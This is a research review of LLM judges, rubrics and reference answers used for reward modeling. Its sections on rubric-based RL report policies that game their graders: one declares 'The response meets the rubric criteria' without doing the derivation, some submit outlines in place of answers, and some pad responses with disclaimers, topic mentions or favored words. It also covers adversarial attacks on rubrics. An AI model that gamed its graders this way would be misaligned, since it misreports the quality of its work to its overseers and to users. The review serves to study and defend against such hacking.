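*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares two ways of writing a checklist. In the direct method, a model turns the user's instruction into yes/no questions. In the candidate-based method, the model reads responses of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. In a manual comparison of checklists for 50 instructions, the candidate-based checklist was better overall in 56% of cases and the direct one in 38%. Policies also learned more from the candidate-based checklists.

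The researchers wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot users. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored two responses to each instruction on each checklist item. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same 7B model on preferences from two scalar reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, and from the same 72B judge without a checklist.

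| Policy's score | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Judge, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
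| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The judge with a checklist beat the same judge without one in every row, which is good evidence that explicit criteria improve the training signal. The first three benchmarks test whether a response meets specific requirements, so they suit a policy trained on checklists. On the two general chat benchmarks, the Skywork model produced a better policy than the checklist did.

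The adjusted scores are the closest this experiment comes to a test of bias. On AlpacaEval, adjusting for length cut the Skywork policy's gain from 11.3 points to 5.3, and the checklist policy's from 2.7 to 0.9. Length accounts for fewer points of the checklist policy's gain than of the Skywork policy's, but a larger share. On Arena-Hard, both gains grew after the adjustment for style. These results do not show that the checklist made the policy less dependent on length or style.

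The paper's examples are more suggestive. In one, a user asks for a sentence containing "dense", and both responses provide a good one. The Skywork model scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. On RewardBench, the checklist judge was less accurate than ArmoRM in three of the four categories but more accurate on Chat Hard (80.7% against 76.8%), where many wrong answers are polished but off-task. The larger Skywork model scored 89.9% on Chat Hard.

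### Tests with misleading length and formatting

A direct test would have judges compare the same pairs of answers with and without a rubric, with the answers in each pair differing only in a surface feature. *Judging the Judges* comes closest. It includes 50 pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long on average. In another 50 pairs, both answers have the same content, but one has markdown formatting and the other is in plain prose. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it picks the other one.

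The judge used a generic rubric to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, then gave a separate verdict. The table shows length bias with a plain prompt, with step-by-step reasoning, and with reasoning plus the rubric.

| Length bias | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Reasoning and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
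| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

Four of the five judges leaned further toward longer answers with the combined prompt than with the plain prompt. Adding the rubric to reasoning changed the scores by at most 0.10, which could be chance with 50 pairs.

The rubric may have done more harm on formatting. Reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. With the rubric added, the scores rose to 0.74 and 0.73. The combined prompt also ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed, so the rubric was not the only change. But a judge can mistake headings and bullet points for clarity and padding for completeness, so a rubric that names clarity and completeness may give it new reasons to reward formatting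 and padding.

The rubric alone made little difference to accuracy. Agreement with human labels on MT-Bench changed by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But on LLMBar, Llama's accuracy fell by eight points. These results are evidence against generic rubrics, which Gunjal and colleagues also found to be weak. They don't show whether criteria written for each question reduce bias.

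*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested such criteria on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses. In many pairs, the wrong response is at least 1.5 times as long as the right one, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote yes/no criteria from the instruction, without seeing either response. The criteria included requirements the user had not stated, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

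Three scalar models scored between 47% and 50%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2%, which is worse than guessing. Systems that write their own rubrics reached about 58%. Replacing the model-written rubrics with human ones raised accuracy by 27 points, so judges can often reject these responses once they know what to check. However, the researchers also chose pairs for their complex instructions or faulty reasoning, and the benchmark has no versions without the misleading features. The gain therefore reflects both less surface bias and fewer judgment errors.

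Two studies of grading give weaker evidence, because neither compares length bias with and without a rubric. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade all the answers. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and earned almost the same average score (0.875 against 0.868). Lin concludes that the judges rewarded completeness, not length. That is plausible, but a bonus for length could also have hidden a real difference in quality between the two models' answers, and no human graded them. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference, so the criteria were not what made the grading reliable in this test.

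*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared model scores with human scores. On one set of student essays, human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with length, and the model's scores depended less on length. On another set, the model's scores depended on length slightly more than human scores did.

### How a poor rubric misleads a judge

A badly written rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had judges write criteria and then choose the response with the higher total score. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench and a large set of human preferences called PPE.

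| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Some of this loss may come from ties, since a broad criterion that both responses meet can't show which is better. Other criteria favored the worse response or repeated one another.

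Repetition matters for surface bias because criteria such as "thorough", "detailed" and "complete" can all reward the same extra length. Shen and colleagues describe the problem with an upper limit on the probability of a wrong verdict:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ · (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

w holds the weights of the criteria, μ measures how strongly each one favors the better response, and Σ is the covariance matrix of their errors. For m equally useful criteria with equal weights and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the fraction is proportional to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), the same formula that applies to repeated votes. With ρ at 0.3, 20 criteria are equivalent to only about three independent ones.

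Missing criteria cause a different problem. In an example from *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ. An ordinary model-written rubric rewards listing all the companies, clear organization and professional language. A brief, confident overview of a few famous companies passes. A careful answer would admit that the request is impractical, but the rubric has no criterion for that.

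### Better ways to write rubrics

Shen and colleagues' method starts with eight sample responses and a first set of criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards criteria that repeat others or that favor a weak model's responses over a strong model's, and it continues until it rejects most new proposals. On JudgeBench, this increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Finally, the method gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree.

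The resulting rubrics raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 17.7 points, but much of that gain depended on taking half the samples from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o produced all the samples, its accuracy rose by only 6.7 points, to 62.3%. Gemini's answers may have worked partly like reference answers, by showing GPT-4o what a correct solution contains.

Fu and colleagues ask a model to write three to seven criteria in each of five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They combine the lists and remove exact duplicates. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the combined rubric reached 74.8% on JudgeBench, compared with 67.8% for a single-role rubric written after seeing a sample response. Across five judges and three benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by 3.1 to 16.4 points. All the alternatives were also rubrics, so the comparison does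 not show how the same judges would have done without a rubric.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues focus on telling excellent responses from merely good ones, because mistakes about the highest-scoring responses do the most damage. The ideal policy under standard training weights each response in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 gains about 150 times as much weight as one with a reward of 0.5. Their method repeatedly takes the two best responses under the current rubric and asks a model what distinguishes them. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so any bias it has could affect both.

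Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, generate five draft rubrics and choose between them using each criterion's "edge":

edge = pass rate of a stronger model's responses − pass rate of a weaker model's responses

They keep the draft with the highest average edge, add criteria for flaws it misses, and remove criteria that have an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could satisfy. The resulting scores agreed with expert-written rubrics 9% better than those from the best competing method. But an edge doesn't show why the stronger model passes. If the stronger model uses headings in 90% of its responses and the weaker model in 40%, a criterion that rewards headings has an edge of 0.5 and looks excellent. Shen and colleagues' comparison of strong and weak models has the same problem.

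Even a well-chosen rubric can introduce biases through its wording and layout. Besides the order effects that Xu and colleagues found, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, lists a bias from the labels used for scores. It also describes safety judges whose verdicts changed after small edits to the rubric's wording, even though the behavior they were judging stayed the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a rubric's text alone predicts a judge's verdicts. Some of this predictability is harmless, because a demanding criterion will fail most responses, but a criterion's phrasing may also influence the verdict.

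## Keyword and topic matching in rubric graders

As in the leap-year rubric, a judge can credit a response that is on the right topic but lacks the required claim. This is the judge's error if the criterion requires the response to state the rule for century years and the response offers only "special rules apply to century years". But if the criterion is "mentions the rule for century years", the judge may be right to give credit, and the problem is the rubric's wording.

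A more accurate judge would correct the error but not the rubric, and a policy can learn to exploit both.

### Exploiting the grader during training

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a policy gains from a grader's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They chose the training judges, which they call verifiers, by comparing several models' verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives shares of all criteria.

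| Share of criteria (%) | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, medicine | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, science | 67.5 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All three models gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit, and the weaker models gave undeserved credit much more often. GPT-4o-mini served as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, with a separate training run for each judge in each field.

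Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 50, and all three panel members reject criteria that make up 20 of that weight, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it excludes any criterion that even one panel member accepts.

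Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The share of credits that are false can rise without an increase in false credits. If false credits stay at 39 per checkpoint while sound ones fall from 61 to 21, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. But the policy trained under the weak judge also got worse after step 200 on a separate test, HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded using physicians' rubrics. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

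The panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credits given by the strong training judge. On about 3,200 human expert labels in each field, that judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less well, which supports the contrast between the two training judges.

### What the graders credited by mistake

For each of 53,447 false credits, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted these sentences into six types. The examples in the table are invented, but most use a criterion from the medical data, which requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, diluting the blood.

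| Type of error | A response that wrongly gets credit | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | Says that plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this dilutes the blood | 32.9 |
| Incomplete list | Gives two symptoms when the criterion requires three | 3.1 |
| Inferred content | Says that hemoglobin often falls in pregnancy, so the judge assumes the writer knows why | 17.9 |
| Missing support | Recommends iron tablets without the reason that the criterion requires | 16.6 |
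| Concept substitution | Says that total blood volume increases | 8.3 |
| Topical alignment | Says that pregnancy changes the blood in many ways | 21.1 |

Topical alignment is the clearest case of matching by topic. Together with concept substitution, it accounts for 29.4% of the errors. In most of the other errors, the judge accepted part of what the criterion required or filled in what the response left out. The most common error was giving credit when part of a criterion was missing, although the grading prompt required every judge to refuse credit in that case.

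The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. The mix also barely changed between the two fields or during training. This suggests a stronger grader makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. However, the same two models described and sorted all the errors, which may have made the judges look more alike than they were.

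### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a policy could score well under accurate grading and still get worse. They compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions with the strong judge as grader. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

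Without the rubrics, the panel rated the trained model higher only for completeness, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. It rated the trained model 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower overall.

The researchers attribute this to rubrics mostly rewarding a response for including things. An AI classifier sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that require something to be present had 90.2% of the weight, and those that require something to be absent, such as a false statement, had 8.6%. The table shows how often the original and trained models met each kind.

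| Kind of criterion | Share of weight (%) | Original (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| States a specific claim | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

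The largest gains were in disclaimers and topic mentions, which a policy can add to almost any response. Specific claims improved about half as much as topic mentions. Pure topic criteria had only 3.3% of the weight, so removing them would have changed little.

Responses also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Across training on the same prompt, longer responses tended to meet more of the criteria for presence (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no relation to meeting the criteria for absence. The number of incorrect claims rose too. These correlations are consistent with the rubric's balance causing the decline, but they do not prove it.

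The comparison also depends on the prompt for judging without a rubric. Under that prompt, the panel had to count false claims, score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one, and rate conciseness separately. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they target the weaknesses the researchers expected to find, so a neutral prompt might have produced a smaller gap.

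### Credit for claiming to be correct

A response can also refer to the rubric's requirements without meeting them. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy learned to say that its own answers were successful. The policy first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and tried to maximize the score, then trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the rubric grader.

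One task was to derive the Boltzmann distribution, a formula in physics, under a special constraint. The policy described an answer of at least 7,000 words and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The excerpt contained no derivation, but the judge gave the response full marks. A differently trained policy gave formulas and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for mere claims of correctness. The mean score for all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422. It fell to 0.404 after they also removed credit where the quoted text was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. Because only the flagged responses were regraded, their mean score must have fallen by about 0.57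 points in total.

Stricter instructions can also lower the scores of sound answers, and the phrase search left few responses from the other policy to test this on. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every response, and the best 7B policy still averaged 0.829 on science questions, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The false claims also weakened the training signal. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight responses received full credit, so the rubric score could not show which was best.

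In another run, the larger model wrote complete answers without instructions to maximize the score, but the policy learned to write outlines. When a user asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, the policy wrote instructions such as "Discuss the performance implications" and received all 30 points. Regrading the flagged outlines lowered that run's mean score from 0.677 to 0.362.

The other policy had learned from the larger model's word probabilities on the policy's own partial responses, instead of copying finished answers. At step 600, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, although both policies had the same judge. A weakness in the judge may therefore go unnoticed until a policy tends to produce responses that exploit it.

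### How quickly training finds a favored word

Real judges have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to know which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test called CHERRL that adds a known bias to an ordinary rubric score:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects the favored feature and 0 otherwise. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives only the combined reward. The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the step where the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

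In one run, the bonus favored words related to "empower" in instruction-following tasks, and the policy began exploiting it at step 116. In another, the bonus favored closing phrases such as "feel free" in medical answers, and the policy began exploiting it at step 91. When the bonus favored praising their own answers, policies began exploiting it much later, at steps 478 and 460.

Wang and colleagues link this difference to how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. They measured this with an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means the feature was more common in responses that did the task well. In the instruction-following runs, the ratio was 1.09 for the favored "empower" words and 0.53 for self-praise. Ordinary training would therefore tend to discourage self-praise at first, while the favored words could spread along with good answers. The pattern held in all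 six runs where hacking occurred, though that is a small sample.

The policy also performed worse when trained with the bonus for favored words than without it. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training without the bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with it lowered the score to 27.3. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus but only to 44.4 with it.

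The researchers added the bias themselves, so these runs show how fast a policy can exploit a word preference but not how common such preferences are in real judges. They also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs without access to the separate scores. It placed the two starting points at steps 132 and 86, so developers may be able to catch such shortcuts without knowing the favored words in advance.

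### Stating the claim and quoting the evidence

One remedy is to state the required claim in the criterion. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two criteria for a question about ice. One requires a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when it freezes, so the judge must decide what is accurate. The other requires the response to explain that hydrogen bonding causes the expansion, so the judge only has to check for that explanation.

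This reduces the knowledge a judge needs, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will read carefully. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, nearly half the weight was already on specific claims, and their graders still accepted related statements.

Scoring by concept instead of exact wording has a similar limit. It avoids penalizing correct paraphrases, but a judge that is too flexible will accept a related but different concept, as in the blood-volume example. Zhang and colleagues use this approach, which they call concept-tolerant judging. Their full method raised a model's score on difficult prompts in Arena-Hard from 71.0 to 76.5, while rubric training on the original questions lowered it to 68.6. The full method also rewrites the questions to make them easier to grade, so the gain can't be attributed to concept-based scoring alone.

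Requiring a judge to copy the supporting sentence should reduce a different error, in which the judge credits a claim it has only inferred. In *OPD Before RL*, the judge regraded the responses with a new prompt that required quotations, and checking those quotations afterward lowered the mean score by only 0.018. The full effect of quotations could be larger, because the regrading prompt already required them. A judge can still quote a sentence that is on the right topic but lacks the required claim. The separate GPT-4o-mini prompt therefore also told the judge to refuse credit for keywords that appear without the explanation or conclusion that the criterion requires.

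### Criteria for what should be absent

Penalties for errors, padding and irrelevant material would counter the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. However, a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false or irrelevant thing a response might say.

The closest evidence in their paper comes from HealthBench, where criteria for absence have 22.5% of the weight instead of 8.6%. On HealthBench questions, the panel rated the trained model only 0.24 points below the original overall, compared with 1.02 points on the researchers' own questions. Rubric-based and rubric-free verdicts also conflicted less often. Among prompts where both produced a clear majority, the rubric favored the trained model while the rubric-free panel favored the original in 33.0% of cases, compared with 70.4% on the researchers' own questions.

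However, this was the same model, trained only with the original rubrics, so training with more negative criteria can't explain the smaller decline. HealthBench also has different questions and human-written rubrics. A proper test would train two policies on the same questions and change only the share of weight given to criteria that check for something's absence.

### Dropping criteria at random

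*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric's wording unchanged but scores each training step with a random subset of its criteria. All responses to a prompt in that step are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A template that satisfies one criterion earns credit only when that criterion is used.

The researchers explain the method by considering a response's advantage, meaning how far its score is above the group average. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, the average advantage shrinks by the same factor for every response, but the random variation differs:

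variance = f(1 − f) · Σ w²d²

Here w is a criterion's weight and d is the response's mark on it minus the group's average mark. Suppose f is 0.5 and two responses are each four points ahead. The variance is 4 if the first response's lead comes from one criterion with a weight of 4 and a d of 1, and 1 if the second's comes from four criteria, each with a weight of 1 and a d of 1. The second response's signal is steadier, which should favor improvement across many criteria over a trick that raises the mark on only one. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

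The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the rubric grader to train Qwen3 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check progress. The table gives results for the 8B model on ResearchQA (science) and a difficult part of HealthBench (medicine). The late scores and false credits are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Best score | Late score | False credits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
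| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after each model's best point. In science, stopping early would have helped more than dropout, because the model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Even with dropout, the training judge wrongly credited at least 29% of criteria. This is expected if the judge accepts topic matches on most criteria, because a policy that mentions every topic will earn credit whichever criteria remain.

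The method works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicate criteria. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, three near-duplicates are all dropped only 12.5% of the time, so at least one usually remains to reward the same trick. Dropping near-duplicates as a group removes them all half the time, and this version did better at every model size. Dropping about 60% of criteria did slightly worse than using the full rubric. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most also did slightly worse than the full rubric, scoring 27.0 in medicine. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

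Early stopping requires a way to notice the peak, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

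The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when the panel's score peaked.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before a policy exploits them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, had models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%. A response that followed the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that nobody could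 derive the probability scored 36. The grader applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect.

Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and write an answer to exploit it. They counted an exploit as successful if the answer scored at least as high as an honest one and violated a written statement of what the evidence allowed. Rubrics from 11 models were successfully exploited on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on the model.

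On 45 harder questions, the failure rate was 36% to 98%. For the three models given an added instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rate was still 22% to 49%. Rubrics based on the written statements never failed, but this is partly because the same statements determined what counted as an exploit.

The exploit rates also depend heavily on which model checks for exploits. Given the same rubrics, answers and scores, three checking models found exploits on 33%, 76% and 67% of the harder questions. The comparison shows that model-written rubrics can reward unsupported answers, but exactly how often they do is uncertain.

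*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar attacks to repair rubrics. One model writes a response that earns full marks despite a serious defect, a separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. In the paper's simplest example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, and the repaired one also checks the location.

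After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better response in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. The number of criteria barely changed, so longer rubrics do not explain the gain. The full gain depended on the attacker writing deliberately flawed responses. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate defects.

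The repaired rubrics also produced the best results on 13 of 15 measures (five scores for each of three policies). For Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest competing method won slightly more often on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%), but the repaired rubrics led after an adjustment for length (33.6% against 31.9%), which suggests that the policy trained with them relied less on long answers. These results are indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the scores don't measure how many criteria the policy satisfied without providing the required content.

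## What a reference answer does to a judge

A reference answer gives a judge a complete response to compare with, rather than a rubric's separate requirements. This helps most when the judge could not have answered the question itself. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2025) measured the effect of a reference by having models mark answers to reasoning problems as correct or incorrect, with and without the right answer in the prompt. Qwen3-32B was right 95.8% of the time with the reference and 78.9% without it. Ten of the other eleven models also did worse without it, by 6 to 19 percentage points.

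References also bring a judge's verdicts close to human ones when the answer is short and factual. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) compared judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.93 when it graded GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions. Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

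A judge can misuse a reference answer in two opposite ways. It may anchor on the reference, rewarding responses that resemble it and marking down correct ones that differ. Or it may neglect the reference and grade from its own knowledge when the two disagree. Telling the judge to follow the reference more closely should reduce neglect but may increase anchoring.

### Two correct answers and one reference

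Suppose a judge has this reference for the leap-year question: "No. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it." A crude way to measure resemblance is to count shared words:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the reference)

| Response | Correct? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "No. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400." | Yes | 0.86 |
| "It was not, because February 1900 had only 28 days." | Yes | 0.17 |
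| "Yes. A century year is a leap year if 100 divides it." | No | 0.80 |

The second response is correct but shares just the words "it" and "only" with the reference. The third is wrong but scores nearly as high as the first. A language model can compare meanings, so it is less likely to make this mistake, but a judge that relies too heavily on the reference also tends to favor responses worded like it.

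Some prompts instruct the judge to reward similarity to the reference answer. *AI University* (2025), which describes a teaching assistant for an engineering course, includes a prompt that instructs the judge to choose the response that better matches the professor's answer in key terms, order of ideas and examples. A judge that prefers the first leap-year response to the second under this prompt is following its instructions, so the prompt is at fault.

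### Evidence of anchoring

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed while scoring a financial assistant that adding one example of a four-point answer to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They then tested five judges on a five-point scale, with and without a reference answer labelled as worth five points. Adding the reference changed 35% to 49% of the scores. GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.56 points on one dataset and 0.72 on the other.

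These figures measure how much a reference changes scores, but not how often it makes them less accurate. Some of the changes must be corrections, since the reference also gives the judge information about what a good answer contains.

*Curse of Knowledge* is a more direct test, because its weak responses imitated the reference. Judges became less accurate when they saw that reference, so the harm from anchoring outweighed whatever they learned from it.

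### Correct answers in a different form

VerifyBench offers some evidence about the opposite error, in which a judge rejects a correct answer because it looks different from the reference. It has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people checked every label. The answers are numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice selections or short texts.

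A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two. Only 291 of the responses are correct, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%.

| Accuracy (%) | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 71.8 |
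| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| math-verify (a program with fixed rules) | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Rejecting every response | 50.0 | 70.9 |

On the hard set, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did barely better than they would have by rejecting every response. Disagreements among five models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, determined which responses went into the set, and this probably lowered those two models' scores.

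Yan and colleagues examined the responses that judges most often got wrong and found that judges had rejected many of them for their form. Judges marked lists of values wrong because the order differed from the reference, and expressions wrong because they were not simplified. GPT-4o's accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.8% for all numerical answers but 87.1% for those with several values, and 90.2% for all expressions but 78.1% for equations. Accuracy also falls when the judge accepts a wrong answer, so these figures don't measure how often it rejected a correct one.

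Whether such a rejection is an error also depends on the grading rules. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a family of models trained to check answers, and its rules count an answer as incorrect if it is not fully simplified, even when it is equivalent to the reference. A judge that rejected an equivalent answer for this reason would be wrong under VerifyBench's standard. A developer who trains a policy with such a judge rewards a particular form as well as a correct result.

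Newer work suggests that the problem remains. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a synthesis of research on such judges, reports that general-purpose models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose about 8. It also reports that specialized checkers are more accurate overall but reject some valid variants of the right answer. False rejection is not always the main error, though, and in one test the paper cites, a language-model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%.

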